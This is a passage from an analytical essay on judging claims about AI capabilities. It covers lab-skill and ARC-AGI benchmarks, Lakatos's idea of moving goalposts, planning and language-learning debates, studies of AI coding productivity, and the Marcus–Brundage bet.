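The example's numbers are invented, but we can compare them with the trial. Even with *r* at 0, the model in the example multiplies the chance of success by 3, while the upper end of Hong and colleagues' intervals is about 2.6. So the 2025 models probably helped their users less than the example assumes. The wrong answers that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the conversations are a likely reason. For many participants, the chance of a correct explanation must have been far below 0.9, however well the models scored on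 written tests.

### Testing the missing parts

Researchers have begun to build written tests of judgement, and models do less well on them. In August 2026 the software company Benchling released a benchmark based on changes that scientists had made to published procedures. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine models did on 149 such problems. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34% and 47%. The models were weaker where the answer depended on a sense of what an expert would consider the best or most likely option, and this sense resembles Collins's collective knowledge.

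*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses records from real laboratories to pose 20 problems about which experiment to do next. The model sees what the scientists knew at the time but not what they decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge, so they seem to have lacked a sense of what mattered.

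These scores need the same caution as any others. The company behind *LabBench* wrote the problems, ran each model once on each problem, and made problems harder if they were too easy. The marking also treats the laboratory's own decision as correct, although another experiment might have been just as good. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult problems and didn't measure how well experts do on them. If experts working alone scored 45%, which is plausible given their 22% on SecureBio's test, the models' results would look very different.

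OpenAI also warns, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, because scientists choose their clearest images for publication. Its own benchmark uses raw data from 100 routine tasks. This covers more of the judgement the work requires, but like the other benchmarks it involves no manual work. Sivakumar and colleagues say they did not measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

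Trials that do measure this are slow. AI companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of 2026, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as a future possibility. According to METR's post, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, but finding capable staff is the bigger problem.

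Among forecasters who had seen the first trial's result, the median prediction was that only 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, according to Parry and colleagues.

The reanalysis of the DNA task suggests a more precise test. If newer models gave all 77 people a workable plan and 41% of them still carried it out, about 32 would succeed instead of 12. If the number stayed near 12 despite correct advice, the main obstacle would have to be the lack of something the advice couldn't supply.

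## When may a sceptic fairly say that the test was the wrong one?

The sceptics who said that written tests leave out laboratory skill had a good point, at least about the models of 2025. But every test leaves something out, so anyone whose prediction has failed can say that the test was the wrong one. Critics call this moving the goalposts, which means protecting a claim from refutation by changing the standard of success after someone has met it. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how the new standard relates to what the sceptic said before the result.

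### Lakatos's classroom

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, set out the possible responses to a counterexample as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that if a polyhedron has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, then

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher starts the proof by imagining that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. If you cut out one face, you can stretch the rest flat on the blackboard and count there.

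A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has the corners, edges and faces of both cubes, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that it isn't a polyhedron. He calls it a monster and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. Alpha produces more counterexamples, including a picture frame, for which the total is 0, and Delta keeps changing the definition. Alpha suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as any shape that fits the formula. Nothing could refute the conjecture under that definition, but nobody could learn anything about shapes from it any more.

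Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. A more honest mathematician might list the exceptions and say, for example, that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with hollows or tunnels. But a list doesn't explain why the formula fails for those shapes, and it can exclude shapes that fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that a cube with a square hole drilled through it has a tunnel but still fits the formula.

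A better response is to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. If you remove a face from the hollow cube, the rest won't stretch flat. The teacher had assumed that every polyhedron would, so the theorem must be limited to those that do. Mathematicians who understood such failures later found a more general formula. For a single closed surface with *g* tunnels, whose faces have no holes in them, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*. This gives 0 for the picture frame. It also predicts −2 for a frame with two openings, which anyone can check by counting.

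Lakatos later judged scientific theories in much the same way, by whether a repair led to successful new predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he criticised Marxists for explaining their failed predictions only after the event. For example, they had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised country, but it took place in Russia.

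His work suggests a test for people who revise a claim about machines. A revision is fair if:

- it follows from the reason the sceptic originally gave
- it holds people to the same standard as machines
- it makes a new prediction that could turn out to be false.

The condition about people isn't from Lakatos, but most claims about what machines can't do compare them with people. Bar-Hillel's remark about ad hoc rules meets all three conditions. If a program had translated his toy box sentence, he could fairly have asked it to translate the pair about the inkstand, because the pair requires the same kind of everyday knowledge, people find it easy and the program might have failed. Demanding that the program enjoy the story about the boy would have been what Lakatos called monster-barring.

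A revision that fails the test may still be true, but it is a new claim and needs its own argument. Even if the revision is fair, the original claim is still wrong. Hofstadter admitted that he had been wrong about chess, and other sceptics could do the same.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he wanted puzzles where prior knowledge would be of little use. They require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

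He also had an explanation for why language models did badly. In his view, a model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing and responds to a prompt by fetching one that fits, but it can't combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar task. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5%, far less than programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules.

In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on the contest by the organisation that runs the benchmark, reported that entrants had raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. It called the lack of a winner after five months "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Later that month, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Entrants had to publish their code, so their failure was little evidence of what a company might have built in private.

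Chollet immediately gave up a large part of his position. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that it had fixed the basic limitation of language models. He still maintained that making GPT-4 bigger could not alone have produced this result. This revision was fair because it followed from his original reason, as he thought o3 searched for a new series of steps for each puzzle. It also implied that a bigger model of the old kind would do badly, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released two months later, scored about 10%.

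He had less evidence for his explanation of o3's success. He admitted that he could only speculate about how the model worked. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

Chollet also announced a harder set of puzzles in the same format, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had been working on it since 2022, which counts against the charge of moving the goalposts. Another good reason to replace the old puzzles was that a combination of contest entries that used little computation could now score 81% on them. Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new set even with a great deal of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released, which wasn't the one ARC Prize had tested, scored about 3%. But ordinary people averaged only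 about 60%. ARC Prize calls the puzzles easy for humans because at least two people solved each of them, which is a lower standard than most readers would assume.

| Benchmark | Task | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o, 5% | o3, 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | o3, about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, over 80% (February 2026) |
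| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn to play a game without instructions | GPT-5.5, 0.43% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a player can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and even its goal, by trying things. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the benchmark's launch, said that success would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system gains little by trying everything.

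The leading models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In April 2026 ARC Prize published its results from 458 human players. "We do not yet have AGI," it wrote in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. "This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

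In July OpenAI objected that the test made its models forget. ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. That estimate is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that each person solved them all or did so efficiently.

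OpenAI had a stake in the result, but its objection was fair. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so testing machines without this memory isn't an equal comparison. The objection also led to a prediction that restoring the memory would raise the scores of later models too.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning and summarised long conversations. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which changed what Astra could remember but didn't tell it how to play.

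Astra's 99.9% better shows whether it can learn these games, but its 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models because all of those scores came from the same standard harness. Many people instead compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and that difference is still impressive.

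A sceptic could still say that an intelligent system should manage with the standard harness, because it can write notes for itself. ARC Prize says something similar about a future AGI. Researchers could test whether people meet that standard by having a different person make each move, using only the record of the game and the previous players' notes. If these relay teams did much better than 62.7%, the sceptic would have a good point.

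ARC Prize also reports that one of its own predictions failed. Before the launch, it expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the AI could solve. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The prediction followed from Chollet's definition of intelligence and could have come true, so ARC Prize deserves credit both for making it and for admitting it was wrong.

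### Did ARC Prize say beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI?

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Chollet had said this about the first ARC puzzles long before Astra's success. In December 2024 he wrote that they were "not an acid test for AGI" and that ARC Prize had repeated this dozens of times that year.

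It was easy to miss, though. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* notes that the name "ARC-AGI" gives the impression that solving the puzzles amounts to AGI, and the statement about the receipt probably reinforced that impression. ARC Prize's position is consistent, since its puzzles could work like the written driving test, where only a failure is decisive. But an organisation that announces low scores as proof that AGI hasn't arrived should expect people to treat a high score as proof that it has.

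Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, he can keep making new tests only as long as ordinary people can pass them. Two of the ideas that ARC Prize is considering for its next benchmark, recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, would break the rule. They may be worth measuring, but most people have never made a major innovation, so a system's failure to make one wouldn't show that it is less general than a person.

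### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues made this claim about autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, when they work "by themselves". They argued that such a model spends about the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is, so it can't be searching for a plan and must be retrieving something that resembles plans in its training data. They proposed pairing the model with a separate program that checks its plans.

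The group's main test was Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers later used. To find out whether models were relying on familiar words, the group also made a version that replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" but kept the rules the same. In September 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tried both versions on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

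| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary language model on the undisguised puzzles | 62.6% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planning program | 100% | 100% |

The group acknowledged the large improvement but pointed out that o1-preview solved only about 24% of longer puzzles and often produced plans for puzzles that had no solution. They called o1-preview a "large reasoning model" to distinguish it from a language model.

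That defence was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI hadn't explained how o1 worked and it might have contained a separate search program. Before o1 came out, Kambhampati had also limited his claim to models working by themselves. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a description of its reasoning model, R1, which is an autoregressive transformer with no separate program to search for answers or check them. DeepSeek had rewarded it for correct answers during training.

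R1 shows that the defence is true of how developers train reasoning models but not of how the models run. The models still use about the same amount of computation on each token, but they write many more tokens, which gets them past the barrier in the way Merrill and Sabharwal's results would suggest. It is still plausible that models trained only to predict text plan badly, and a good score from such a model on disguised puzzles would refute this. The claim that autoregressive models can't plan by themselves is false, unless planning means more than solving puzzles like these.

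Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp provided stronger evidence in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave three reasoning models problems from an international planning competition and compared them with LAMA, a classical planner that had won an earlier competition. GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems without tools, and LAMA solved 204. When the researchers disguised the names in the problems, GPT-5 solved about 150. LAMA's performance didn't change, because it doesn't use the names' meanings.

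This drop confirms a prediction sceptics had made, but people also reason better about familiar things. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but in a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three-quarters chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age. A drop in performance on unfamiliar material therefore doesn't show that machines can't plan, because the same argument would show that people can't reason.

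A sceptic would be equally unfair to insist on the guarantees of a classical planner, since people can't offer them either. When Kambhampati's group gave an ordinary Blocks World puzzle to 50 people, only 39 found a valid plan. An engineer choosing software to run a warehouse may well want a guarantee, and so have reason to buy a classical planner, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 can't plan.

### Impossible languages

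Noam Chomsky's argument is about what machines can learn. He holds that children can learn a language from limited evidence because they are born able to learn only certain kinds of grammar. For example, the rules of human languages depend on how words form phrases, and no known language has a rule that puts "not" three words after the verb. Linguists call a language with such rules impossible.

In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" because they have no built-in limits on what they can learn. This suggests that a language model should learn an impossible language as easily as a real one.

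Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made several altered versions of a large body of English text and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each. In one version they reversed part of each sentence, in others they shuffled the words, and in another they moved verb endings four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s".

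They measured how well each model predicted new text in its own language. If a model gives the next word a probability *P*, the word's surprisal is −log₂ *P*, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

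The models generally learned the impossible languages less well than English. Some of this was inevitable, because nobody can predict the word order of a randomly shuffled sentence. But the researchers also shuffled sentences by a fixed pattern for each sentence length. These shuffles lose no information, since anyone who knows the pattern can undo them, yet the models still learned the resulting languages less well. This counts against the idea that the models learn everything equally well.

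Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, challenged the use of surprisal to measure grammatical knowledge. They gave eight models sets of sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", along with versions that had different endings. "Water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is grammatical but odd, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but makes no sense. If surprisal were a good sign of bad grammar, it should have been highest for "water cold". Instead, it was about as high for "cold tears" and higher for "cold laptops".

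Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal to judge grammaticality with judging how salty a dish is from people's faces. Disgust is a reliable sign of too much salt if nothing else is ever wrong with the food, but people may also be disgusted by too much oregano. They are right that a low probability doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. Their experiment has less bearing on Kallini's result than their title suggests, because Kallini's group compared how well models learn whole languages, and didn't use surprisal to decide which sentences are grammatical. Leivada and colleagues also suggest that models are more surprised by shuffled sentences because these look less like their training data. That can't explain Kallini's result, since each of Kallini's models had learned from text in its own altered language.

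The linguist Tim Hunter raises an objection that is closer to Chomsky's original reason. In the language with late verb endings, the model has to count words and also connect parts of a verb that are far apart. Kallini's group compared it with a language in which the parts are next to each other, so distance alone might explain the difficulty. A fair test would compare a rule that counts words with a rule that depends on phrases, with the same distance in both. If Chomsky is right, models should learn the two equally easily, whereas children should not. Hunter's objection is therefore testable, but he acknowledges that his own analysis doesn't settle the matter.

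Neither side can be sure that the languages it calls impossible really are impossible for people because, as Leivada and colleagues concede, nobody has a solid theory of which grammars people can't learn. Researchers can't ethically test this by raising a child on shuffled English. Adults can learn some impossible rules as a kind of puzzle, and brain scans suggest that they then rely less on the areas they normally use for language.

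If Chomsky's defenders say that a model proves his point by learning an impossible language at all, however slowly, they can cite his remark that such programs have no limits. But they then give up the claim that models don't distinguish between possible and impossible languages, since a model that learns the impossible ones more slowly does distinguish between them.

### Retreating objections

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to ZDNet Korea, they complain that sceptics respond to each AI success by conceding it and predicting failure at the next task. They see this as stubbornness, not a scientific theory.

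Their best argument is that we should judge machines by the evidence we use to judge people. We don't expect a physicist to be Einstein before we call her intelligent, and nobody is good at everything. They also point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent, so a machine's lack of a body shouldn't count against it either. This argument rules out many bad objections, such as the claim that models can't have general intelligence because they haven't discovered anything like relativity, which would also exclude almost everyone who has ever lived.

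The charge that sceptics are retreating is less convincing when it combines the views of different people. Kambhampati wrote about planning, Chomsky about grammar, and Bender and Koller about meaning. If one of them is wrong, another who raises a different objection isn't thereby retreating, and may have been raising it all along. To show that someone has retreated, a critic has to find what that person said before.

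Chen and colleagues also need to say what would count against their own view. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth across different areas, but they could interpret "sufficient" to fit almost any result. About seven weeks after the commentary appeared, the best models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people could learn to play. OpenAI later showed that the harness caused part of the gap, but even when GPT-5.6 Sol could remember its reasoning, it scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average person. In the spring, a sceptic had good evidence for doubting that AI learned new things as well as people did, even though Astra's results superseded that evidence in September.

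### LeCun and the driving lesson

When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Elon Musk said it showed that superintelligence had arrived. In a reply quoted by NDTV (2026), Yann LeCun pointed out that we still don't have "level-5" self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

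LeCun was disputing the word "superintelligence", not the proof, though some readers took this as another retreat, from mathematics to driving. The word usually means being far better than people at nearly everything, and one important counterexample is enough to refute that. He had also used the example of the teenage driver for years to argue that machines need far more experience than people do because they lack a good model of the physical world. His objection therefore follows from his original reason.

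It does less well on treating people and machines equally. As one reader quoted by NDTV remarked, the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. She has spent them learning how objects move and what people are likely to do, much of which helps her drive. Level 5 is also a very high standard, because the car must be able to drive itself anywhere, and in any conditions, that a human driver could manage. A teenager with 20 hours of practice may be dangerous on an icy mountain road at night. It would be fairer to ask whether a system that has never driven, but has as much general experience as its developers like, can learn to drive as well as a new driver after 20 hours.

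That version makes a prediction. If LeCun is right about what current methods lack, a system built on a large language model will need far more than 20 hours. If it doesn't, he should give up the argument. He might say that a successful system was no longer a language model, as Kambhampati's group said of o1, so he should state in advance which additions would make it something else.

### Shrinking the standard of success

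Enthusiasts can also change the test, by making it easier. Another reader told LeCun that it was "irrelevant" what we call level 5, because self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Those cars disprove the claim that no machine would ever drive safely in traffic, but not LeCun's statement that no car can drive itself everywhere, because they operate only in limited areas. Musk likewise lowered the standard for superintelligence when he inferred it from one proof, which a mathematician had worked on with the machine for months.

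OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do most paid work better than people. When the company launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman then described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did. Under the charter's definition, they would need evidence about work to decide. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on one test of professional tasks and 41.4% on another, but without human scores for comparison, these results don't show that it outperforms people at most jobs. If AGI is instead a spiritual concept, no evidence could show that Astra falls short of it, just as no counterexample could refute Delta once he defined a polyhedron as whatever fitted his formula.

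Brockman could have made a fair revision by saying that what matters about general intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do, and that Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of it. People meet that standard by definition. It also implies that Astra should be able to learn an office's unfamiliar software and habits about as fast as a new employee, which an employer could test in a week.

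## How much evidence is enough?

Suppose an employer gives Astra a week to learn her office's software. Whether a week is long enough depends on what the employer wants to know. If someone has told her that no AI could ever learn the firm's booking system, one genuine success would refute that. But if she wants Astra to make bookings without supervision, she needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and one good week is poor evidence about a mistake that happens once in a thousand bookings.

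If a system errs independently with probability *p* on each case, its chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% after about 300 cases. A run of 300 correct meeting-room bookings is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but it takes about 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for booking rooms but is far too high for filling prescriptions. The cases also have to be typical, because success on 3,000 easy bookings doesn't show how often the system fails on difficult ones.

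### Six kinds of evidence

We can arrange the evidence about a capability in order, from what is usually cheapest to collect to what is closest to everyday use.

| | Evidence | Doubt it mostly removes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A benchmark pass | The system can't answer such questions at all | It may have memorised answers or used a shortcut |
| 2 | A pass on new or altered questions | It had memorised the answers | The questions may cover only part of the ability |
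| 3 | Agreement among different measures | The score was a quirk of one test | All the measures may share a fault |
| 4 | Success on the whole task | It lacks some skill that the tests left out | It may have needed so much help that it saved nobody any work |
| 5 | A controlled trial with people | The people would have done as well without it | Other people or newer systems may get different results |
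| 6 | Results in ordinary use | The benefit disappears outside a trial | Something else may have caused the change |

These kinds of evidence are not ranked by strength. Results in ordinary use come last, but a trial is often better at showing what caused an improvement. Many claims also need only one kind of evidence. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis refuted the claim that AI would never help to prove a major theorem, without a trial.

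### Coding benchmarks and trials

Software is a good place to work through the list because researchers have collected so much evidence about it. When SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 33% of its tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% in November 2025. OpenAI's audit later found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, so memory could explain part of the rise.

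New tasks help to show whether a model has just memorised the answers. In September 2025, Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which used projects that it thought AI developers were less likely to have trained on. GPT-5 had scored about 75% on the older benchmark but solved only 23% of the new tasks. It could evidently do some programming that it hadn't memorised. But the drop doesn't show how much of its earlier score came from memorisation, because the new tasks were also harder.

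New questions can quickly stop being useful. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

Other benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. On the leaderboard that Zhu studied, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A high score on one is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. A coding test and a general knowledge test may rank models similarly mainly because newer models do better on both, in which case the similarity is little evidence that either test predicts useful work. Favorable reviews from programmers who read a model's code would be more informative, because they might notice faults that automatic tests miss.

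Making software involves finding out what customers want, writing the code, reviewing it, releasing it and keeping it working. SWE-bench tests only the coding. If an AI system turned a customer's vague request into a program that the customer kept using, that would show that it could do every part at least once. But it might not have saved anyone time, because people may have taken longer to explain the request and check the work than they would have taken to write the program themselves.

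A trial can test this by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer (Quartz, 2026). People who use a tool every day can evidently be wrong about whether it helps, so their recommendations are weak evidence.

METR later found signs that newer tools did save time, but called the evidence unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The tasks they submitted were probably ones where AI helped less. Such trials become harder to run as people come to depend on the tool.

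### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where conditions for AI were very favourable. The company paid for coding tools without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project, and merging it adds them to the project.

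The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests but includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

These figures compare the company with its own past, so they include the effects of every other change over the period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This gave a more conservative estimate of 1.46 times. That may be too low, since better models and shared know-how reach everyone at about the same time, and the method subtracts improvements that everyone shares. But developers chose when to start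 using the tools and how much to use them, and more productive developers may use AI more.

The researchers also tried to measure the effect of individual model releases. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that they couldn't credit the gain to any particular model.

Developers don't seem to have responded to the company's announced target by splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer began using AI, with little change at the announcement. He and colleagues say these checks are evidence against gaming the target but don't show the value of the added code.

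The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. By the end, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%. Developers didn't have to undo changes any more often than before, but some faults take a long time to appear.

The study is ample evidence that AI can write code that a real company will use. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI, and the company was still merging about 85% of all requests. The study is not enough to show that the company made twice as much useful software, because nobody measured its usefulness.

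It may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and took about nine months to double. The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022, but in older ones it was about 12% and could have been due to chance. METR's programmers worked on mature projects. In randomised trials with short, self-contained tasks, people had finished 21% to 56% faster.

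### From code to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because some developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately.

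The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a numbered version of a program issued for people to use.

| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
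| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared, but their total use in the three months after launch, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't increase.

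Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to bottlenecks. AI produces code faster, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which is low. Suppose, for illustration, that both inputs matter equally at some stage of production. Then its output is

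*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code coming in, *H* is human effort, and all three quantities start at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because people can't deal with any more. Doubling the human effort as well doubles the output.

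If this is right, a model's coding score could rise to 100% with little effect on what reaches users. That effect could also grow quickly once AI takes over reviewing, as it had begun to do at the company He et al. studied.

Some of the shrinkage may come from how the researchers counted. If a team releases a new version every month, it may put twice as many improvements into each one without changing the number of releases. Quartz notes that code written today may not ship for months, and that the study doesn't cover software companies make for their own use. People also have limited time to try new apps. The share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience rose, which could mean the additional apps were poor or that nobody had discovered them yet. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

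Companies often announce what share of their code AI writes, but this is a poor measure of how much AI adds to their output. Daniotti (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of what AI wrote must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

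A manager who wants to know whether the tools will help her team write code can reasonably rely on the figures for commits and pull requests. But those figures are a bad basis for predicting how much AI will add to the economy, because that depends on whether anyone uses the software.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

With so many figures available, an enthusiast can cite the lines of code and a sceptic can cite the downloads. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on what would count. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, did so in December 2024. Gary Marcus, the critic of language models who helped to write the account of the Winograd challenge's defeat, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI can do at least eight of these ten things:

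- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it
- read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
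- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 10 in 11, or about 91%. Both men pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charities.

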